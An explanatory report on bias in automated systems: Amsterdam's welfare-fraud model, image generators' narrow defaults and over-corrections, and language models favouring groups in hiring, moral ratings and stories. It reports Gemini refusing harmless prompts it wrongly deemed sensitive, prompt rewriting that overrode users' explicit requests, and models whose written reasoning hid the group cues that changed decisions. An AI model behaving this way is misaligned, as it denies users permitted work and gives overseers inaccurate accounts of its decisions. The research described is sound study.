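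The choice of measure could also explain part of a reversal. In the earlier data, equal false positive rates would have given Dutch applicants a false positive share nearly a third higher than that of the others. This effect can't explain much in the pilot if its applications were typical. If the base rates were 5% and 7%, for example, 95% and 93% of applications would have nothing to find, and with equal false positive rates the false positive shares would differ by only about 2%.

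Chance is a more serious possibility. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the reported gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability would fall to about one in thirty. The investigation also divided applicants in eight overlapping ways by sex, age, nationality and parenthood, so one or two misleading gaps would not be surprising. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which Lighthouse Reports calls substantial.

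These figures need some caution because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, though the differences did not change the conclusions.

### Objections from the people it would screen

Amsterdam had consulted a Participation Council of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, for three main reasons:

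- The model used variables such as year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- By the council's figures only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so it was disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to find them.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city answered the first objection by removing age and reducing the number of variables. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it did not accept the advice to stop, and de Koning doubted that any version would have persuaded the council. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

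The changes affected the model's inputs, but the Participation Council objected to scoring applicants at all. Even a perfectly balanced model would have processed the data of the 97% who had not committed fraud. The council's 3% figure covers only fraud, though, while Smart Check was meant to find any serious error, including honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. By the city's account of its purpose, the tool could therefore have benefited more people than the council's figure suggests.

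Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. The pilot was far too small to rule this out. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and four age bands gives 32 groups with an average of 50 people each. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants, the city would be comparing groups with about five wrongful flags each.

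The city's main reply was that caseworkers are biased too. The city executive argued in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to Amsterdam's audit office about algorithms in general, that well-designed algorithms can be more objective than officials. It also agreed with the auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, later objected to its cancellation on similar grounds, because the city went back to a process its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

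This is a good argument for measuring what caseworkers do, but it doesn't show that Smart Check was better than they were. In the pilot, the model had the same two biases as the caseworkers and, according to Lighthouse Reports, led to more investigations. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told reporters that the council's members had always called the old process discriminatory.

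The dispute has continued elsewhere in the Netherlands. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and wants public bodies to stop using such systems before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026). Investigations by people have also been suspected of discrimination. *Mogelijke discriminatie bij UWV* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) describes Dutch media reports from October 2026 that the national benefits agency UWV fined people with surnames suggesting a migration background more often and more heavily. The agency apologised for discriminatory remarks by some employees but said the analysis did not yet support any conclusions about the fines.

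Amsterdam has since planned a simpler test of its own enforcement. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a part. Random checks subject some innocent people to investigation, the harm Smart Check was meant to reduce. But they also provide a sample of cases that no caseworker had selected, which Smart Check's training data lacked.

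## People in generated images

An image generator's failures are in what it shows. It makes no decisions about real people, so there are no false alarms to count. A user who asks for fifty pictures of a doctor may get much the same person in each. Developers have widened the range of people shown by changing the training data, tuning the models and rewriting users' requests before the generator receives them. Some of these corrections went too far and produced pictures that contradicted history or the user's request.

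### Why the defaults are narrow

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with two commercial models, using four prompts that describe nobody in particular. Face-analysis software labelled 96% of the people as white, with little difference between the models. The models differed sharply in the sex of the people they depicted.

| Prompt | Men, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
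|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Image generators therefore don't all default to men, but these two both showed little variety in the people they depicted. Most of the people were also young, with an average apparent age of 32 in OpenAI's pictures and 27 in Google's. The racial labels are a program's guesses. Balestrio measured skin tone separately, and it varied more in Google's pictures than the labels suggest.

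The cause is partly the training data, which is largely captioned pictures from the internet. Captions tend to mention a person's race or sex only when the writer finds it noteworthy. If people write "a Black doctor" under one photograph and "a doctor" under another, a model learns to associate the plain word with white doctors. Balestrio cites earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, applied the label "person" more readily to white and male faces.

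Generators can also exaggerate the patterns in their data. Many of them, including Stable Diffusion, use a setting called guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely. In idealised form,

chance of a picture ∝ p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w

where w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1, the generator reproduces the proportions in its training data. Suppose the data has equal numbers of men and women, but the word "scientist" accompanies pictures of men twice as often. At w = 1, two-thirds of the generated scientists are men. At 7.5, a common setting, the ratio of men to women rises from 2 to 2^7.5, or about 181, and more than 99% are men. Real generators follow this formula only loosely, but it shows how a moderate imbalance in the data can become a nearly uniform set of pictures.

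### How a filter removed women

OpenAI found a different cause while preparing DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company used software filters to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data. It set the filters to miss as few of these as possible, so they also discarded many harmless pictures. The filters removed about 5% of the data.

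OpenAI's data filters removed images of women disproportionately. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" only 6% less. When OpenAI trained one test model on the original data and another on the filtered data, the first drew mostly men for the prompt "a ceo" and the second drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters themselves may have been biased. An article collected in the AI Incident Database described the result as erasure, another kind of harm to women, whom the filters were partly meant to protect.

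OpenAI used reweighting to correct the imbalance that filtering had introduced. In its example, a filter removes half of a dataset's cat images and three-quarters of its dog images, and giving each remaining dog image a weight of 2 restores the original balance.

The real data had no such neat categories. OpenAI therefore trained a second program to estimate whether a given picture came from the original or the filtered dataset, and calculated

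weight = probability of "original" / probability of "filtered"

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the original dataset rather than the filtered one gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept the program that estimates this probability simple so that it would detect broad types of picture that the filter had made rarer, and not learn the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values.

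Measured against the unfiltered data, the correction was almost exactly right. It did not address the bias already in that data, so a model trained this way would still draw chief executives mostly as men. For DALL·E 3 the following year, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the most explicit material, which also meant that filtering removed fewer images of women.

### Rewriting the request

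In July 2022, OpenAI began adjusting DALL·E 2's output to reflect the diversity of the world's population. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts, such as "firefighter", that describe a person without giving a race or sex. With the technique, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but the announcement didn't give the starting rate or explain how the technique worked. Researchers soon noticed that the system seemed to be secretly adding words such as "black" or "female" to prompts, according to a New Scientist report listed in the AI Incident Database.

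OpenAI described the method more openly for its next generator, DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in the pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT, which already expanded users' requests into detailed prompts, to describe a wider range of people. After the change, "a portrait of a veterinarian" produced a more varied set of vets.

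Rewriting a prompt can change what the user asked for. OpenAI admitted that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a developer who asked in January 2024 for a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt gave the children five different ethnic identities.

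Popular AI also cites an account by Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben of instructions that Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions required ChatGPT to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". If it chose among five ancestries, one of them white, a doctor would be white one time in five, which many users would accept. But if it applied the same rule to four German soldiers in 1943, all four would be white in only one request out of 625. The instruction had disappeared by the following month.

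A vague instruction to "be diverse" is a poor fit for a generator that usually makes one picture at a time, because diversity is a property of a set of pictures. The easiest way to follow the instruction is to always draw someone from a group that is usually missing.

Raza, Powers and colleagues found this pattern in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) when they added diversity instructions to prompts for five occupations. The ten software engineers drawn by xAI's Grok-2 changed from all men to all women, none of them white, so the set was no more varied by gender than before. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo drew ten white women as nurses without the instructions and ten Black women with them. In Google's Imagen 4, the share of women among software engineers rose from zero to 90%, while the nurses went from all women to 60% men. Each combination of model, occupation and prompt had only ten pictures,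 so small changes mean little, but a change from no women to all women is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people at the start of February 2024, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were posting results that were plainly wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) reported that a request for a German soldier in 1943 could return Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms, and a request for the pope could return one who wasn't white. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

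Raghavan, the senior vice president who explained the failure, gave two causes. The tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people did not account for cases where a range was wrong. Gemini had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Exempting historical subjects from the tuning would have prevented the false pictures but not these refusals.

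Google has not said exactly what it tuned. According to The Decoder, Gemini probably rewrote prompts much as ChatGPT did, and Raghavan's account neither confirms nor rules this out. The programmer John Carmack argued at the time that companies should publish such rules and stand behind them. Users who can read a rewritten prompt can tell whether the rewriting or the image model changed their picture. OpenAI now shows developers the revised text, according to Popular AI.

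Google brought back pictures of people in stages. In August 2024, its *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying customers, starting in English, with a new model, Imagen 3. Google said it had improved its test sets and had people try to provoke failures. It did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that some free users got the feature about a year after the pause, and Ryan dates the change to February 2025.

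### Four kinds of prompt

The same tuning was reasonable for a picture of a dog-walker but absurd for one of a wartime soldier because the two prompts require different things. It helps to sort prompts into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | A faithful result | Over-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | "a doctor" | Any plausible doctor, with a range over many pictures | Nearly every doctor comes from a group that used to be missing |
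| Statistical | "a hundred typical doctors in this country" | A mix that matches the real figures | An even mix, whatever the figures |
| Historical | "a German soldier in 1943" | Someone who fits the record | Someone the record makes impossible or very unlikely |
| Explicitly specified | "a white veterinarian" | What the user asked for | A different person, or a refusal |

When a user asks for a picture of a doctor without specifying race or sex, no single picture can get either wrong, but a large set of pictures can show too narrow a range of people. How broad that range should be is a matter of choice. In 2022, OpenAI aimed to reflect the world's population. By 2025, it said there was no single correct balance and hoped eventually to adapt pictures to the user's location. These targets conflict because a set of doctors that reflects the world's population would look odd in a leaflet for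 a clinic in Nairobi or Oslo.

When a user asks for a typical doctor, the profession's demographics and the number of pictures both matter. Suppose 60% of a country's doctors are men. If a generator draws a man every time, each picture is defensible as typical, but a hundred of them make it look as though the country has no female doctors. Drawing men 60% of the time makes the set accurate. A group portrait avoids the problem because one picture can show the proportions.

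**A pope.** "The pope" usually means the current pope, whose appearance is known, while "a pope" could mean any of more than 260. All of them were men according to the Catholic Church's list, so showing a woman would be historically inaccurate. Race is less certain. Tradition gives African origins to three early popes, Victor I, Miltiades and Gelasius I, but nobody knows what they looked like. A dark-skinned pope is therefore possible, but is probably not what someone who types only "a pope" has in mind. There is no historical record for a pope in the year 2200, so that request belongs with the unspecified prompts.

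An image generator asked for a German soldier in 1943 would almost always draw a white man if it matched the army's true proportions. The army did recruit some Indian prisoners of war and men from Soviet Central Asia, so an Asian man in its uniform is possible. But these recruits were a small part of an army of millions, and viewers tend to assume that a person pictured without context is typical. Someone writing about the Indian recruits can ask for a picture of them specifically.

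Raghavan gives a white veterinarian and "a Black teacher in a classroom" as examples of requests that Gemini should simply follow. The user has already chosen the person's race, which is the choice a diversity rule is meant to make. OpenAI's policy goes further and lets the user's request override historical accuracy too. Under that policy, a request for a Black pope in 1500 should produce one, because the user knows they are asking for fiction.

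A system has to recognise what kind of prompt it has before deciding how much variety to add. Some prompts will remain ambiguous, and for those the system could ask the user or offer several versions.

### Who is harmed

Narrow defaults mostly harm the people missing from the pictures. One set of pictures showing only male engineers does little damage, but companies, schools and newspapers can use the same few generators, and the omission then recurs wherever they use them. People in the missing groups also have to specify their race or sex to get a picture that resembles them, while others get one without asking.

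When a system over-corrects a prompt that doesn't specify who should appear, the group that now disappears suffers the same kind of harm the correction was meant to prevent. If the prompt was explicit, the user loses time and control. Popular AI describes someone drawing a storyboard in 2022 who found that a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next. A system that refuses requests for one group but accepts the same requests for others also insults the group it refuses to depict.

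False historical pictures mislead people who don't know the history. They can also hide the past exclusion of the groups they add. A picture of the American founding fathers that includes Black delegates suggests that Black people had a say in a constitution that protected slavery. A picture of a Black soldier in Nazi uniform places a member of a persecuted group among the persecutors. On this view, such pictures harm the people they were supposed to include, because they hide what others did to them. Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) treats such images as part of a longer history of distorting the past, which AI now amplifies.

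The Decoder mentions the possible defence that image generators are not meant to be historically accurate. Theatre and film often cast actors without regard to the race of the historical figures they play. But their audiences know this, whereas a user who asks for a photo of a soldier in 1943 has no reason to expect the soldier's race to be invented.

The errors also had political effects. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* argues that they seemed to confirm fears that other groups were replacing white people. A US executive order later cited such images.

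### The factuality tax

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a diversity instruction reduces historical accuracy. They compiled 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group that took part in it. They used a language model and Wikipedia to identify which races or sexes were present, and two people checked a sample and found about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of each group, with and without a diversity instruction, and classified the faces with software.

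The table shows the results for race with DALL·E 3 under one of the two instructions tested. Accuracy is how often the images matched the record on whether each of seven racial groups was present or absent. The last column converts the paper's diversity score into a number of groups.

| Added to the request | Accuracy | Racial groups beyond the number on record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 1.3 |
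| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The instruction caused a drop of about eight percentage points. The drop was smaller with Stable Diffusion, at three to five points, perhaps because that model responds less to instructions of any kind.

DALL·E 3 was often wrong even without the instruction, and its pictures already showed more racial groups than the record supports. Some of that excess may come from the face software. If it mislabels one face in a crowd of white people as Latino, the picture is counted as showing a racial group that isn't there. The comparison between rows is more reliable than the figures themselves, since the same software produced every figure. DALL·E 3 may also rewrite prompts on its own, in which case the first row also reflects some intervention.

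Looking up the facts first restored all the lost accuracy and added more. Asking a language model to reason step by step was less reliable. In some cases its output correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event but still included a plan to add women, because the instruction called for diversity. The result for Wikipedia probably overstates the benefit somewhat, since Wan and colleagues searched Wikipedia in the same way to write the answer key. It still suggests that a system can keep a diversity rule for open requests and depict history accurately if it checks the facts before applying the rule.

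For much of the past, nobody has a reliable standard for judging who should appear in a generated image. *Synthetic History* (2025), whose benchmark covers general activities in broad periods, had to use a language model's estimates of who would plausibly have taken part. The paper describes these estimates as a coarse approximation that carries the language model's own biases.

### Can a generator improve on both counts?

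OpenAI tested for both too little variation and over-correction when it replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two generators on open prompts for one person, such as "a doctor", and on prompts that should allow no variation, such as "the founding fathers". OpenAI made 20 pictures for each open prompt to see whether the people in them varied.

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
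|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Open prompts that gave both sexes | 35% | 46% |
| Open prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Attributes as expected where there should be no variation | 92% | 97% |

The newer system showed a wider range of people when the prompt left room for it and made fewer errors when the prompt didn't. This is the best evidence that developers can reduce one failure without worsening the other, although it comes from the company's own tests. More than half of the open prompts still produced only one sex in 20 attempts.

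Some groups remained underrepresented despite the wider range. Indians and East Asians together make up more than a third of humanity but only 4% of these pictures, and the East Asian share fell. The correction brought Black people roughly to their share of the world's population, which was OpenAI's 2022 standard, but did almost nothing to bring Asians closer to theirs. A single measure of racial variety, such as the share of prompts that produced more than one race, would not show this.

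Results also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's 2023 trial of an early version of DALL·E 3 found mostly white women, its 2025 test of DALL·E 3 found mostly men, and Raza and colleagues found mostly Asian people in all five occupations they tested. The prompts differed, and the rewriting of those prompts may have differed too, so audits of the same generator can produce different results without any of them being wrong.

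### Where the failures persist

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models. They generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations and checked the results against US workforce figures. On average, women make up 50% of the workers in these occupations but were 24% of the people in the pictures. About 48% of American scientists are women, but 1% to 18% of those in the pictures were, depending on the version. Even in ten occupations that the researchers classed as historically female, 58% of the people pictured were men.

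Newer versions were not steadily better. The share of men was 77% in the first two versions, 81% in the third and 70% in the fourth. The fourth was the most balanced overall, but it showed the highest proportion of white people, and 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 91% in the real workforce. The earlier versions had shown a slightly higher share of female pilots than the workforce has. The researchers used software to label the pictures, and one researcher agreed with it on the person's sex in 48 of 50 checks, so labelling errors can't explain gaps this large.

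OpenAI has published less about its newer image generators. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) give detailed figures on violent, sexual and other prohibited pictures but none on the range of people shown. Balestrio's figure of 97% white for GPT Image 1.5 suggests a much narrower range than the 67% OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, but Balestrio used only four prompts and accessed the model outside ChatGPT. Without a repeat of OpenAI's own test, nobody outside the company can tell whether the range has narrowed.

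Companies have eased the over-caution that Raghavan described, at least in their policies. In Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in 2025 that the company was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to a narrower focus on real-world harm. But complaints about unwanted variety continue. Popular AI cites a user of Adobe's Firefly who reported in September 2025 that it mixed ethnicities in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions, though one complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

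Stereotypes persist in how generated images show people relating to each other, as well as in who appears. In 2023, contributors to Africa Is a Country published examples of "white saviour" pictures from the image generator Midjourney, in which white helpers attend to suffering Black or brown people. In December 2025, reports described similar pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro. Measures that count the races in a group picture can miss this problem, because a picture of one white doctor treating six Black children counts as varied.

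## Language models that favour one group over another

Researchers have found that language models favour one group over another when screening job applications, answering moral questions and writing stories. In hiring tests, most recent models slightly favour women over men and Black applicants over white ones. In 2023, the usual complaint was that models favoured men and white applicants. Post-training does change how models treat groups, and many researchers blame the post-training meant to make models more inclusive, but nobody has shown that its inclusive content is the cause.

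### The paired test

Researchers test whether a model favours one group among equally qualified applicants by giving it copies of an application that differ only in the applicant's name or stated identity, and comparing its decisions. Economists have long sent such applications to real employers.

For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

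OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, it invited only the white-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If the model had no racial preference, those 1,396 pairs should split roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this lopsided.

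A model with a gap near zero can still respond to names. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, favouring the white name in 871 and the Black name in 904. Individual applicants gained or lost interviews when only the name changed, although neither group lost on average. The test also can't measure whether a model picks good employees, because the applicants are invented.

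### Hiring

Early tests mostly found traditional stereotypes. Kotek and Dockum (2023) reported in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* that four models were three to six times as likely to choose an occupation that fitted the stereotype of a person's sex. GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap was also close to that of human employers, who favoured white names by 1.6 points in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

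The newer models that Gao and colleagues tested either favour the opposite group or show no preference. The table shows seven of the 14 models, and a positive number means that the model favoured white or male applicants.

| Model | Released | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
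| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names and none favoured white ones. Ten of the 12 tested for sex bias favoured women. The evidence that the direction of bias reversed between generations is weaker than the evidence for the current bias, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2023 in the sample.

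Gaps between groups can be much larger when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. Earlier studies, including one by Tamkin and colleagues in 2023, had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with simple prompts. But when they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, while keeping the instructions against bias, the gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2% to 11% for Mistral Small 24B. Across all the models and settings, gaps in interview rates reached 12% and always favoured Black and female applicants.

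Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the prompt included a description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6% to 9% if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's group. An employer who read the explanations would therefore have found nothing wrong.

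In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 models to choose between two candidates whose sex, race and disability were stated outright. Each model made 70,800 choices across 177 occupations. All 20 models that had been through post-training favoured women, and 18 of them favoured Black candidates. On average, these 20 models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. At that rate, a model choosing between an otherwise identical man and woman would pick the woman about 53 times in 100. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education.

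These models are closer to parity than human employers are on race and disability, but further from it on sex. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than white applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled applicants, and women received 4% more than men.

Other recent tests found bias in the same direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports higher scores for female names in a Japanese setting, although the difference was not significant for one of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B.

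### Combined groups, age and disability

An average advantage for women can hide a disadvantage for one group of men. Suppose a model invites 54% of women of either race, 50% of white men and 46% of Black men. Women are six points ahead of men, and Black applicants are two points behind white applicants. Neither figure shows that the racial gap falls entirely on Black men, while Black and white women are invited at the same rate. To find this, researchers have to report results for every combination of race and gender.

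Wang and colleagues checked combinations of race, gender and disability, and found that the effects add up. They estimate that a model would choose a disabled Black woman about 14% more often than an otherwise identical white man without a disability, because the advantages for being Black and for being a woman outweigh the penalty for being disabled. A disabled white man gets only the penalty. Effects may not add up in the same way elsewhere. A 2024 study by An and colleagues found discrimination against Hispanic applicants, particularly men.

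Language models also disadvantage older applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models from different providers, each before and after post-training. After post-training, the models were 3.6 points less likely to choose an applicant over 45 rather than one under 35. Eight of the ten models shifted in that direction.

When many models share a bias, applicants have a harder time escaping it by applying elsewhere. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. After post-training, 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones were excluded. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. The overall rate tripled after post-training, from 5.6% to 17.3%, mostly because the models agreed more about who was qualified.

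### Moral judgements

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Over 50 attempts at each question, GPT-4 rated harassing a woman as less acceptable, with an average of 1.00, than harassing a man (3.34) or sacrificing one person (3.61).

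Fulgu and Capraro also described a bomb that an expert could disarm only by using violence on an innocent bystander. GPT-4 gave an average rating of 6.40 when a woman called Amanda would hurt a man called Adam, and 1.75 when Andrew would hurt Anna. But when they asked it directly to rank harassment, abuse, torture and sacrifice by how wrong they were, it treated male and female victims alike. A developer who asked only the direct question would have missed the bias.

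In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) repeated part of the experiment on ten newer models, asking each question 50 times. The table compares six of them with GPT-4.

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
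| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman, and none showed the reverse. The gap ranged from about a quarter of a point for Claude Fable 5 to the full six points for Qwen3.6. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V4-Flash treated men and women equally but gave opposite answers on whether the abuse was acceptable, so equal treatment does not guarantee a sensible judgement.

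Fulgu and Capraro blame post-training, mainly because GPT-4 showed a large gap for abuse but not for torture. People have a general tendency to protect women from harm, which psychologists call moral chivalry, and a model could learn it from ordinary text. But that tendency should apply to torture as much as to abuse. Abuse is more central to public debate about violence against women, so they concluded that trainers had probably taught GPT-4 to be especially sensitive to that subject.

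The newer results weaken this argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits it perfectly, but GPT-5.5 has a gap of more than four points for torture as well, and Mistral Small 4 has a significant gap for torture but not for abuse. Ordinary text could also explain the original contrast, since people write far more about the abuse of women than about the abuse of men. Neither study tested a model without post-training, which would have been the direct way to find out.

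### Characters in stories

Models also over-represent some groups in tasks that don't involve judging people. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to begin a story about a character in one of 106 occupations, 75 times for each occupation. Depending on the model, women were typically the main characters in 65% to more than 80% of the stories. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

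Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most male to most female and found that the order in every model's stories was still closer to people's stereotypes than to the real workforce. Raising the share of women in every occupation can leave the order unchanged. If a model raises the share of women from 5% to 20% among mechanics and from 60% to 95% among teachers, there are more women in both jobs, but most mechanics are still men.

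Stories about animals show almost the opposite result. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study in which six leading models continued a story about a talking bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit. In 23,800 responses, 57% of the characters were neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. Cats were female more often than any other animal, but only 7% of the time. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. If so, the precaution removed female characters far more thoroughly than male ones.

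GPT-4o, which was in both studies, usually made human workers women, but no model in the animal study made more than 4% of its characters female. The most likely explanation is that developers have worked on the cases that researchers often test, such as women in male-dominated occupations, and that the correction doesn't extend to animal characters. This could also explain why models penalise disabled and older applicants while favouring women, and why instructions against bias work in simple hiring tests but fail in realistic ones. The animal study alone can't prove this, because people writing about animals also default to males and often call an animal "it".

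Another experiment by Fulgu and Capraro shows how unstable such patterns are. They gave GPT models short phrases in the style of a schoolchild and asked for the likely writer's name, age and gender. GPT-3.5 always chose a girl as the writer when the child loved playing football or had blue as a favourite colour. On a scale from 0 (the writer always fitted the stereotype) to 1 (the writer never did), GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 on masculine phrases and 0.05 on feminine ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.25 and 0.03.

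Some asymmetry is reasonable here, since more girls play football than boys wear skirts. But of the ten newer models that Bolzoni and Capraro tested, only two had a significant asymmetry in the same direction, while three had one in the opposite direction and five had none.

### Does post-training cause the tilt?

The usual explanation is that developers reward models for being inclusive, and the models learn to favour the groups that the training was meant to protect. The best test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except for leaving the material about inclusion out of one copy's post-training, and then compare them. None of these studies did this. The next best evidence comes from comparing base models (models before post-training) with their tuned versions and examining the tuning data.

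Much of the evidence people cite is weaker than that. Gao and colleagues infer the role of post-training from differences between generations of models, but the main training data also changed between generations. They also suggest a common mechanism because models that favour Black names tend to favour women. But across the 13 models tested on both race and sex, that correlation is only about 0.3, and it is close to zero without GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chen and colleagues compare GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, which made men the main characters in 82% of its stories, but GPT-2 XL is much older and smaller, and post-training is only one of many differences between the two models.

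Wang and colleagues compared ten tuned models with their base versions in hiring decisions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models' preferences were tiny. For example, the chance of choosing the woman from an otherwise identical pair rose from about 50.6% to 53.2%.

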